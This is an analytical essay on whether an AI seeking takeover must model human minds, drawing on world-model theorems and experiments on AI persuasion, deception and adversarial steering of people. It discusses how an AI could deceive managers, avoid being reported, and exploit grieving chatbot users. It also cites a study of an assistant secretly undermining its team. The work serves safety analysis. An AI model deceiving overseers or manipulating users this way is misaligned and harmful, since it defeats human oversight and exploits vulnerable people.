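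Treating people as planners with a goal does seem to improve prediction a little, and it helps more with people who plan well. Jacob and colleagues took programs that imitate human chess players and let them look ahead for moves that lead to a win. For players rated around 1900, strong amateurs, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, it rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%.

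### What kind of game a takeover is

If a takeover resembled chess, step 3 would be false, because an AI could prepare by playing against itself and win without knowing anything about people. Some parts of a conflict might be like this. An AI breaking into a network that another system defends is playing something close to a two-player zero-sum game, and so is a drone swarm fighting another swarm.

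The early stages look much more like Diplomacy. An AI that still depends on people needs some of them to supply it with electricity, trust its reports and give it access to other systems. These people share interests with it, at least as far as they know, and they also compete with one another. For example, a company may welcome an AI's help against a rival. An AI that had learned to run a government only among copies of itself might do as badly with human officials as DORA did with human players.

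Even in a purely hostile contest, the minimax guarantee may be weak. It secures the value of the game, which is a draw only when the game is balanced. If an AI starts out on computers that people can switch off, that value might be a 5% chance of success against people who respond as well as possible. People will probably make mistakes, which raises the chance. But to plan around a particular mistake, such as a guard skipping the night check, the AI has to know that these people make it. The guarantee is therefore more useful to an AI that is already strong, which fits the earlier conclusion that the need to predict people shrinks as the gap in power widens.

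Self-play also requires a simulator. Straka and colleagues wrote one for Generals.io that runs over 40 million turns a second, which was possible because the game has a page or two of fixed rules. Nobody has a similar set of rules for how a government ministry behaves. To practise a takeover in simulation, an AI would need simulated people who react roughly as real ones do, so somebody would have to build a model of people first.

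### What a general agent must have learned

An AI might still get by on skill and reflexes, without a model of how people respond, unless it is good at many different long tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have a model of its environment, as long as the environment meets certain conditions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed something like doing without a model for intelligent behaviour as a whole when he wrote that the world is its own best model.

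The environment consists of a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment then moves to another state with some probability. For example, an office manager might have an empty inbox (the state), the agent might send her a budget request (the action), and she might approve it (the next state). P is the probability of that transition. The agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

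A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. One sequence might be sending the request, getting approval and then ordering the computers. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it has. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can pursue every goal up to some depth n, and that its chance of success is lower than the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ (delta). If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

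They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, and that the error of the estimate obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent has to press one of two buttons and then send the manager 25 budget requests, waiting each time until her inbox is empty again. The left button succeeds if she approves at most k requests, and the right button succeeds if she approves more than k. When k is 0, a competent agent will press the right button unless approval is very unlikely. When k is 25, it will press the left button, which always succeeds. It switches somewhere in between. If she approves half of all requests, it should switch when k is about 12, and 12 out of 25 is close to the true probability of 0.5. An agent whose choices did not depend on how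 often she approves would switch in the wrong place for some managers and lose too many bets.

Each of the 25 requests counts as two subgoals, one for returning to the empty inbox and sending the request, and one for the outcome. The button adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 51. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is 50 × 0.9 = 45. If P = 0.5, the top is also 0.5, and the error is at most the square root of 0.5/45, or about 0.105. An observer could tell that the manager approves between about 40% and 60% of requests.

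The error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that often fails. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent would, but if it does at least that well on goals of depth 451, P can still be estimated from its choices to within 0.105. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average, and it improved as they learned to handle longer goals.

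### Why rare reactions may go unlearned

Suppose the manager usually approves or rejects a request, but 1% of the time she finds it odd and reports the AI to the security team. For P = 0.01, the same n and δ give a maximum error of about 0.021, which is about twice P, so an estimate of zero is well within the bound.

If a manager has a 1% chance, P, of reporting each request, the chance that 25 requests lead to no report is 0.99^25, or about 78%. An agent that has to bet on "no reports" or "at least one" should therefore bet on "no reports", and so should an agent that thinks reports are impossible. A perfect agent would make the same choices for any probability up to about 2.7%, so we can't use its choices on these bets to distinguish a manager who reports one request in fifty from one who never would. To reduce the maximum error to half of P, the agent would have to be competent at goals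 about 880 steps deep.

Rare reactions could matter a great deal in a takeover. If an AI sends 100 unusual requests and each independently has a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 63%, and one report may be enough to end the attempt. An agent could therefore be general enough to satisfy the theorem at depth 51 without knowing about the reaction most likely to stop it.

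This limits what the theorem can guarantee. An actual AI may know more, for example from having read about employees who reported suspicious software. An agent would also have to learn about the rare reaction if its goal depended on it, as staying undetected for a year does. But then the support for step 3 comes much more from that particular goal than from the agent's general competence.

### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

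The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this *myopic* kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to produce the best immediate result, but not how likely. For example, a program can always show the video a viewer is most likely to click on next without knowing whether the chance is 5% or 60%. The page tests that companies use to hold people's attention are similar, so the theorem doesn't imply that they produce a model of those people.

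An agent with only one goal also needs to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find that a perfect strategy for a single goal reveals n log m bits about an otherwise unknown environment with n states and m actions. That is about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, whereas a full description would need 1,900 separate probabilities. A takeover is a single goal, though a very complicated one. A system that had somehow learned only how to take over might know which action to take in each situation but very little about what would happen if it acted differently.

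It is hard to see how a system could learn that without trying many takeovers, so in practice the danger probably comes from systems that become generally capable first. Still, the theorem's conclusion depends on breadth, and an AI can be broadly capable without being good at dealing with people. An AI that excels at chemistry and programming but regularly fails to get a manager's approval doesn't meet the theorem's conditions for states that involve the manager.

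### Chance, hidden states and what people keep to themselves

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never acts at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises its choices can hide some of its ignorance, so the failure rate must be below one half and the bound is looser. For 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 when P = 0.5 and about 0.09 when P = 0.01. The second figure is nine times the true probability, which makes the problem of rare reactions worse.

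Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see. This could support step 3, since an AI cannot see what people believe or feel, but the result holds only if the agent is good at goals that concern the hidden states themselves, including goals it could achieve without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the agent's goals concern only what it can observe, even a perfect agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities at all. For example, an AI can observe whether it has won a manager's approval, but not whether she is sincerely convinced, unless it counts her saying so.

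*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows more exactly which hidden differences an agent has to keep track of. Suppose two managers both reply "Fine, thanks", but one is satisfied and the other found a mistake in last week's report. The first has an 80% chance of approving the next request, and the second has a 20% chance. An agent that remembers last week can predict their decisions correctly 80% of the time, but one that treats the managers alike will average 50% however it guesses. To perform well, an agent therefore has to remember differences that lead to different behaviour.

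The agent could store only that a mistake in a report lowers the second manager's chance of approving, without representing the manager as suspicious. Nayebi's result also doesn't require the agent to distinguish between two people who feel differently but will behave identically in every situation the agent's goals test. For example, a person who is content and one who has given up may approve the same requests for years.

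### Applying the theorem to a takeover

Two of the theorem's other assumptions fit people badly, and it is difficult to satisfy one without violating the other. If the manager discovers that a request was a lie, she will check later requests more carefully. This changes the probability that she approves them, but the theorem requires probabilities to stay fixed. *MetaMind* (2026) gives this as a reason models built for a single agent fail once other agents adapt, and proposes that programs infer the other agents' goals and beliefs instead.

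Describing the states in more detail can restore fixed probabilities, so that a manager who has never been deceived and one who has been deceived once count as different states. But then the AI can never get back to the first state, and the theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other. The proof needs this because the agent has to try the same thing 25 times under the same conditions. A takeover is an even clearer case, because humans by definition can't reverse it, so nobody can bet on how 25 takeovers of the same world would turn out.

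The theorem fits the routine work that might come before a takeover much better. An AI that handles thousands of requests, complaints and schedules meets similar situations repeatedly, and people's habits change slowly enough for a fixed probability to be a fair approximation. If it reliably steers people through long sequences of such tasks, it has probably learned how they usually respond. This supports a modest version of step 3, in which the AI knows people's ordinary reactions quite well. It gives less reason to expect the AI to predict accurately how they would react to something that has never happened before, such as finding out that an AI is trying to take power.

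The theorem also yields a model of transitions between states. If those states describe only what people do, the model will not describe what they feel. Richens and colleagues add that the model is implicit in the agent's choices, which leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. They decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Even if the states did include feelings, the agent might not have to learn what the feelings cause. Suppose the manager is both frightened and silent. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing whether one feature of a state causes another that occurs alongside it. The agent would know that fear and silence go together and what tends to follow them, but not whether she is silent because she is afraid. A mental-state model has to include that causal link, because it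 treats emotions as causes of behaviour. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt found that an agent does need such causal knowledge if it has to cope with changes to the environment. An AI trying to get the manager talking by calming her down would be relying on such a change, because it would be altering her fear and expecting her silence to end.

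## Experiments on persuading and deceiving, with and without a model of the other person's mind

An AI that calms a frightened manager so that she will talk is using planning theory of mind, because it chooses its action to produce a particular mental state. Experiments, mostly with language models trying to influence paid volunteers, suggest that there are several other ways to persuade or deceive people, which would weaken step 3 of the argument.

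### A target that only planned disclosure can move

Moore and colleagues built a text-message game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes, which vary from game to game.

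Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target values safety, speed and trust equally. A proposal gains a point for each of these it increases and loses a point for each it decreases. The table adapts an example from the paper, with made-up scores.

| What the target knows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also that A speeds up development and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
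| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to mention the facts about A and C and say nothing about B. If it mentions only one of those two facts, the result is a tie and the target stays with C. If it tells the target everything, the target chooses B. The persuader also needs to know what the target likes, since a target that dislikes fast development would treat the news about A as a reason against choosing A.

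In the first experiment the target was a program, which Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It believes whatever facts it hears about the proposals and always picks the one with the highest score. It answers questions about what it knows and likes but volunteers nothing, and charm has no effect on it. Of the nine facts, the persuader must share two and avoid another two, while the other five make no difference. A persuader who picks six facts at random, with repeats allowed, has a (7/9)^6 or 22% chance of avoiding both harmful ones. If both are avoided, there is a 34% chance that the six include both of the necessary ones. The overall chance of success is therefore about 7.5%, and picking more or fewer facts at random lowers it.

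Persuaders could see what the bot knew and liked in "revealed" games but had to find out in "hidden" ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of its revealed games but only 6% of its hidden ones, no better than chance. Human persuaders won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones. The human results come from 124 people who had played in a study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* An older model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern as o3 in that study.

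The conversations suggest why o3 did so badly. In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 kept saying that a proposal would speed up development and increase public trust, and found out only after its fourth message that the bot disliked both. It then made up a size for each effect to make the proposal look better, but the bot considers only whether something goes up or down, not by how much.

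Moore and colleagues think people used a model of how the bot's knowledge and preferences caused its choice, while o3 relied on associations between situations and arguments that tend to work. They accept that there are other possible explanations, such as o3 being poor at planning over many messages, losing track of what it has learned, or doing badly with a partner as unhelpful as the bot. They also distinguish finding out what a target wants from working out which facts will sway it, and o3 was far better than people at the second task once it could see the bot's preferences. Its weakness may therefore be quite narrow. A persuader with a fixed script (ask what the bot knows, ask what it likes, then try combinations of facts) might do well without understanding much about minds in general.

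### The same game with people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In one experiment, they assigned the targets likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that fitted these best. In another, targets acted on their own preferences. They had reported these in a survey, and persuaders in revealed games saw their answers.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
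|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the targets were people, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game in hidden games with assigned values, and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations, and found that o3 would have persuaded it in only 2% of them. The human persuaders' messages would also have persuaded the bot in only 2% of hidden games.

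Given what they had learned, targets with assigned values virtually never made a worse choice than the bot would have, so bad choices don't explain this result. But they tended to volunteer what they cared about, and they could go along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good. Targets with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation about ocean energy, a target chose proposal B after asking how it would help marine life. o3 had answered by describing slow turbines that protect fish and a fund for restoring kelp and coral, although the game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered a few broad outcomes.

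The samples are small. Moore and colleagues aimed for 100 games for each combination of persuader and condition, but they dropped every game in which the target's opening choice did not fit the assigned or reported values. Excluding these and unfinished games reduced the experiment with assigned values from 413 games to 184, and the one with real values from 422 to 146. In hidden games with people, the difference between o3 and the human persuaders could be due to chance. In revealed games, o3 did better than the human persuaders in both experiments.

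The 94% figure comes from 18 revealed games, of which o3 won 17. Being told the target's mental states appears to have helped a great deal in those games, since o3 won only 10 of 23 hidden games. But the exclusions had removed 65 of its 83 completed revealed games, and when Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, the gap between revealed and hidden was no longer statistically reliable. The survey answers had failed to predict the excluded targets' own first choices, so o3 was probably working from a poor description of them, which may explain the change. If so, information about a person helps only when it is accurate, but 18 games are too few to establish this.

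o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may well ask better questions. Its results still count against step 3 in its general form, because a system that showed no sign of planning theory of mind with the bot persuaded people at least as often as other people did.

### Personal details and checkable claims

o3 gave its targets more facts than human persuaders did in all three experiments. Much larger studies suggest that supplying facts is a big part of what makes AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and an average conversation moved them about 9.4 points compared with a control group.

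Some of the models had information about the participant, such as their initial rating, their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and party. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising persuasion from 8.3 points under a plain instruction to 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

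Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Many of the claims were wrong. When a version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped, because telling another model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims is strong but not conclusive evidence of what made the messages persuasive, because the instruction to use facts may also have changed their tone or structure.

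Another part of the study comes close to testing a behavioural model. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's rating, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the gain from personalisation, but commercial models gained only 0.6 points. The program learned which messages tend to come before a change in the rating, without being given a theory of why people change their minds.

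The 0.43-point figure measures the effect of adding a file of personal details to a conversation, not the full effect of knowing about the listener, because a model without the file can still use what the participant writes. Someone who mentions that their mother waited nine hours in a hospital corridor reveals more about their view of health spending than their age or party would. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that difference may come from responding to the person, and some may come from having room for more facts.

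### Larger effects, and results from 2026

Other studies have found more benefit from personal information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages ChatGPT tailored to each reader were significantly more influential than general ones. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differed in that comparison, so the result can't be attributed entirely to personalisation.

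*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals with false personalisation did worst in both. BRBot had a similar problem in Diplomacy, because it relied too heavily on its model of people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that personalisation only works with richer information, such as personality or moral outlook. That could explain some of the small effects, since a person's age and party don't predict well what would change their mind.

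*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physiological data could make a chatbot more persuasive. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the researchers secretly gave the chatbot measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and instructed it to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. Participants rated this version 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. They moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

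These are large differences for such a small study, but they are weak evidence that the chatbot inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues did not test whether its guesses were accurate. The ordinary version was also not told to think about the participant's state, so that instruction may have contributed to the effect. The chatbot with measurements asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which might be persuasive even if its guesses were wrong.

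*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the evidence that quantity matters. In its experiment, AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved people 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say, rather than from understanding the listener better than an expert does. The experiment didn't test how much the debaters and the slowed-down AI relied on understanding the listener.

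All these results except the donation appeals concern opinions, but an AI seeking power would often need people to do something, such as approve a request or leave a door open. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Instructing the model to supply facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight instructions at getting signatures (16.2 points). The most effective instruction (23.7 points) let the model combine all the methods and choose among them during the conversation. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed.

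This qualifies the conclusion that facts matter most. An AI trying to get people to act may do better if it can respond to the person, but all eight approaches worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. An AI might gain more by choosing whom to approach. It could find people who are already sympathetic by using a list of past donors or petition signers, which is a very simple behavioural model.

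### Planting beliefs by arranging what people see

A deceiver can also mislead people without talking to them, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the false-belief task into a planning problem. A language model has to give Sally a false belief by moving people and objects between rooms and containers, rather than answer where she will look.

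To give Liam a false belief about a clock, the model can let him see it in a cupboard, send him out of the room and then move it to a drawer. A harder goal is to make Ava wrong about what Liam believes. The model can let both of them see the clock in the cupboard, send only Ava out, and move the clock while Liam watches. Ava will then think that Liam expects to find it in the cupboard. Some tasks required the model to achieve up to three such goals at once.

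Each model attempted 600 tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a military base. GPT-5 passed about 80% of them. It was the only model to beat the human group, 40 people who each did 15 tasks after passing two easy ones. Of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 passed 350 and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 209.

Both people and models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. To give Liam a true belief, the model only has to show him the clock, but to give him a false one, it must also hide the move from him. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging for safety because it suggests that models may be better at informing people than at deceiving them. It is not very reassuring, though, because the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most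 capable model they tested.

The characters in these tasks are easy to deceive because they go wherever the model sends them, never ask why, and don't want to find anything out. A program could pass by recording who was in the room when each object moved and applying the rule that people expect objects to be where they last saw them. Whether such a record counts as a model of beliefs depends partly on the definition, but it doesn't include feelings. Slater and colleagues say that the models may be using shortcuts. They found that the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding, although the underlying tasks were the same, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar wording.

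Similarly, a burglar who loops a security camera's footage has to know what the guard can see, but he doesn't need to know whether the guard is bored, loyal or afraid of losing his job.

### Steering choices from records of past choices

The clearest evidence that a behavioural model can be enough to manipulate people comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). They trained a small neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices, the rewards they had received and what was on the screen. They considered networks with three to ten internal units. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it practise on the predictive network thousands of times, and tested it on real people.

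In one task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square, and sometimes received a reward. The adversary had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had simply followed the totals. When the target was the left square, the adversary typically rewarded it early on, until people had settled into choosing it. It then assigned rewards to the right square when they were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely found out that it had just as many rewards.

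Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an adversary that received no information about the individual it was playing. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. It placed more of them towards the end, when people tend to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not stay alert. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary achieved it with a single schedule based on how people in general behave.

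The trust game is the experiment most like deception. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with a partner. The experimenters triple the investment, and the partner chooses how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot in the early rounds, especially to people who had invested little, then much less later and nothing in the last round. A human confidence trickster would describe this as winning someone's trust and then betraying it. The adversary learned it from records of how much people invest after different repayments, although its network's internal state may have come to include something that works like a measure of trust.

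Dezfouli and colleagues also used this method for a kinder goal, training an adversary to make both players' earnings equal. It equalised them better than random repayments did. A behavioural model can therefore serve either aim, and nothing in these experiments suggests that learning to predict people made the adversary prefer to treat them well.

The adversary's success did depend on data about people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version on a standard learning algorithm instead of human choices. In simulation, this version got the network that imitates people to choose the target square only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data. So a form of step 3 still holds here, in which influence requires accurate prediction of behaviour but no separate account of beliefs and emotions.

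Later work supports this. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant secretly worked against its human team, using a model of how the members' trust in each other changed. Both a model based on the psychological literature and one learned from data enabled the assistant to harm the team. *Attractor Inversion* used networks of only four units to imitate people's choices in two of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks. It found that the adversary works by changing the overall pattern that people's choices settle into, rather than by tricking them one choice at a time. It also proposed a way to check whether a system's rewards are steering its users.

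These adversaries had big advantages. They controlled every reward or every stimulus, and they had data from hundreds of people doing the same task. Participants earned 40 cents plus about a cent per success, so they had little reason to investigate. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the predictive network may fail when an adversary pushes people into situations that the original data did not cover.

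### When influence needs a mental-state model

A mental-state model seems least necessary for influencing large numbers of people when individual failures matter little. An AI that wants to shift public opinion can give everyone many facts and accept that most people will barely change their minds. Someone who runs a website, a game or a payment system can use a model of behaviour instead, because the same situation comes up thousands of times and the system records how people respond. Hiding an event from someone requires keeping track of what they have seen, which takes more than a count of their choices but much less than a full model of their mind.

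The case for a mental-state model is strongest when the target reveals little, the influencer has few attempts, and a wrong remark can't be taken back. The bot in the hidden games was such a target, and an engineer who suspects that an AI wants too much access would be another. She might approve a request if she thinks it will save her team a week, but refuse it if she thinks it will weaken the backups. Without a record of how she responded to similar requests, the AI has to work out which she believes and what would change her mind.

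Even there, the evidence supports only part of step 3. The bot had knowledge and preferences but no emotions, so winning the hidden games didn't require understanding fear or shame. Wei and colleagues gave their chatbot signals related to emotion but didn't check how it interpreted them. None of these experiments shows that an AI has to predict emotions accurately to get its way.

### Long campaigns and wary people

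A takeover that depended on deceiving people would probably take far longer than these experiments. The political conversations lasted roughly 7 to 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2025 study that people may not choose to have long, demanding arguments with an AI in ordinary life. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. So a conversation can have a lasting effect, but nobody had spent that month trying to keep the participants deceived, and the participants had no particular reason to look for a deception.

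A success rate that is impressive in an experiment may also be too low when everyone in a group must be persuaded. At 94% per person, the chance of persuading all of 20 people would be only 29% if the attempts were independent. This would hardly matter in an election campaign, where a few lost voters are easy to replace. But if an AI is hiding from a security team, one person who isn't convinced can warn the others. The attempts would then no longer be independent, and the chance of persuading everyone might be much lower.

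Wariness has received little study in these experiments. Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through the session. The sensing chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3, but there was no clear sign that it moved people's opinions less. The warning always came at the same point, so tiredness or boredom may also have affected the ratings. Moore and colleagues suspect that people would beat o3 at persuading more reflective targets, who examine an argument instead of going along with a confident speaker, but have not tested this.

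A long campaign could also lead to events that no records cover, such as a company discovering that its AI has been lying for a year. An AI with only a behavioural model would have to extrapolate from milder cases, such as ordinary fraud or software faults. A mental-state model could help by letting the AI reason from causes. For example, the AI could infer that the engineers would no longer believe its reports and would therefore recheck everything it had told them, including things they had never thought to check.

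## Whether predicting people amounts to recognising psychological harm

An AI that can work out how engineers would react to a year of lies knows a good deal about their minds. According to step 4 of the argument, it must then also recognise psychological harm when it causes some. This runs together four abilities, and a system could have the earlier ones on this list without the later ones:

1. predicting what a person will do
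2. representing the beliefs and emotions behind it
3. representing how good or bad those states are for the person
4. classing some of those states as harm

### Testing for each ability

Martin, a widower, talks to a companion chatbot every evening. A program could learn from his message history that he logs on at about nine and answers within a minute when the chatbot mentions his late wife. Comparing these predictions with what Martin does is enough to test them. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on records of people's choices would probably pass a test like this.

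Such predictions leave out why Martin answers so fast. He may find the conversation comforting, or he may feel guilty about keeping the chatbot waiting. As with the dogs and the tunnels, testing whether a program represents this difference requires varying the mental state while the visible cues stay the same. For example, telling Martin that the chatbot doesn't mind waiting should slow him down only if he was answering out of guilt, and a program that represents the difference should predict this.

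Psychologists also ask for explanations. Moore and colleagues mention the "strange stories" task, in which children have to explain why a character, for instance, bluffed or was sarcastic, and a good answer has to cite a mental state. A language model's answers are weaker evidence, because the model was trained on many such explanations and might reproduce one.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern for "sad", "terrified" and so on. Next, they gave the model a message from a user who felt great because a dose of the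 painkiller Tylenol had ended their pain. The "terrified" pattern was stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged.

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of a dangerous situation, since the user felt fine. They also found something closer to a representation of what somebody feels. In passages about two people with different emotions, a later mention of either person brought back the pattern for that person's emotion.

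A system could represent Martin's grief in this way without representing it as bad for him. It might store only that he pays a third less when he is grieving. Testing whether a system also represents what is good or bad for him requires two states that lead to the same behaviour. For example, Martin might log on every night because he is content, or because he has given up on everything else. A system that ranks contentment above resignation, as Martin would, must be using more than their effects on his behaviour.

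Language models appear to have some of this ability. The largest difference among the 171 patterns was between unpleasant and pleasant emotions, and it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words might show the same thing. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose £20, and they readily gave a number. Marks treats it as a separate question whether a model uses such ratings when it makes a choice.

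Even if a system represents Martin's grief as bad for him, it may not know whether anything has harmed him, because he might grieve for his wife whatever the chatbot does. To test whether it can recognise harm, we need cases in which the unpleasant conversation is not the harmful one. For example, Martin might have a sad but helpful conversation about his wife's death, and a cheerful one that persuades him to stop seeing his friends. The system should class only the cheerful one as harmful, even if nobody in it uses the word "harm".

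### A chatbot that earns money from lonely users

Suppose a company trains Martin's chatbot with a reward based on how much money users send within a week of each conversation. To do well, the chatbot has to predict whether Martin will reply, how much he trusts it and whether he will pay. It doesn't have to predict that in four months he will look at his savings, realise what has happened and stop sleeping, because the company will have counted the reward by then.

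Suppose a chatbot's mild request for £20 succeeds with 30% of users, so it earns £6 per user on average. A pressing request, in which the chatbot says it will be all alone without the user, succeeds with 50% and earns £10. Suppose also that the mild request leaves 5% of users in lasting distress and the pressing one leaves 40%. The pressing request earns £4 more whatever the distress figures are, so the chatbot can pick the more profitable request without knowing them.

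Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of what a system trained by reward can afford to ignore. To judge a strategy π in a situation s, the system calculates

T<sub>π</sub>[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

which is the reward for its action A plus the value v of the situation S′ that comes next, discounted by a factor γ. Two models of the world are *value equivalent* if they give the same answer to this calculation for all the strategies and value functions that the system uses. If nothing after the first week counts, then a grieving Martin and a contented Martin have the same value, and a model that is completely wrong about how often users grieve is value equivalent to the truth. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a system can use this principle to learn models that leave out whatever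 is unrelated to its task.

Now suppose the company also counts payments over the following year. Users who are not in distress pay another £40, and distressed users cancel. Per user, the mild request earns £6 plus 95% of £40, for a total of £44. The pressing request earns £10 plus 60% of £40, for a total of £34. A chatbot that assumed 5% distress in both cases would estimate £48 for the pressing request, choose it, and earn £10 less per user than it could have. The chatbot now has to predict distress to earn as much as possible.

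The chatbot needs only a rough prediction, though. It has to know only whether the pressing request distresses more than 15% of users, because above that level the request is the worse choice. It also doesn't have to distinguish users who suffer and keep paying from users who are content. If one user in a hundred has a breakdown, the chatbot might never learn this, for the same reason that an agent can miss a manager's rare decision to report it. If distressed users paid more, perhaps to win back the chatbot's affection, the chatbot would have to predict distress accurately and would earn more by causing it.

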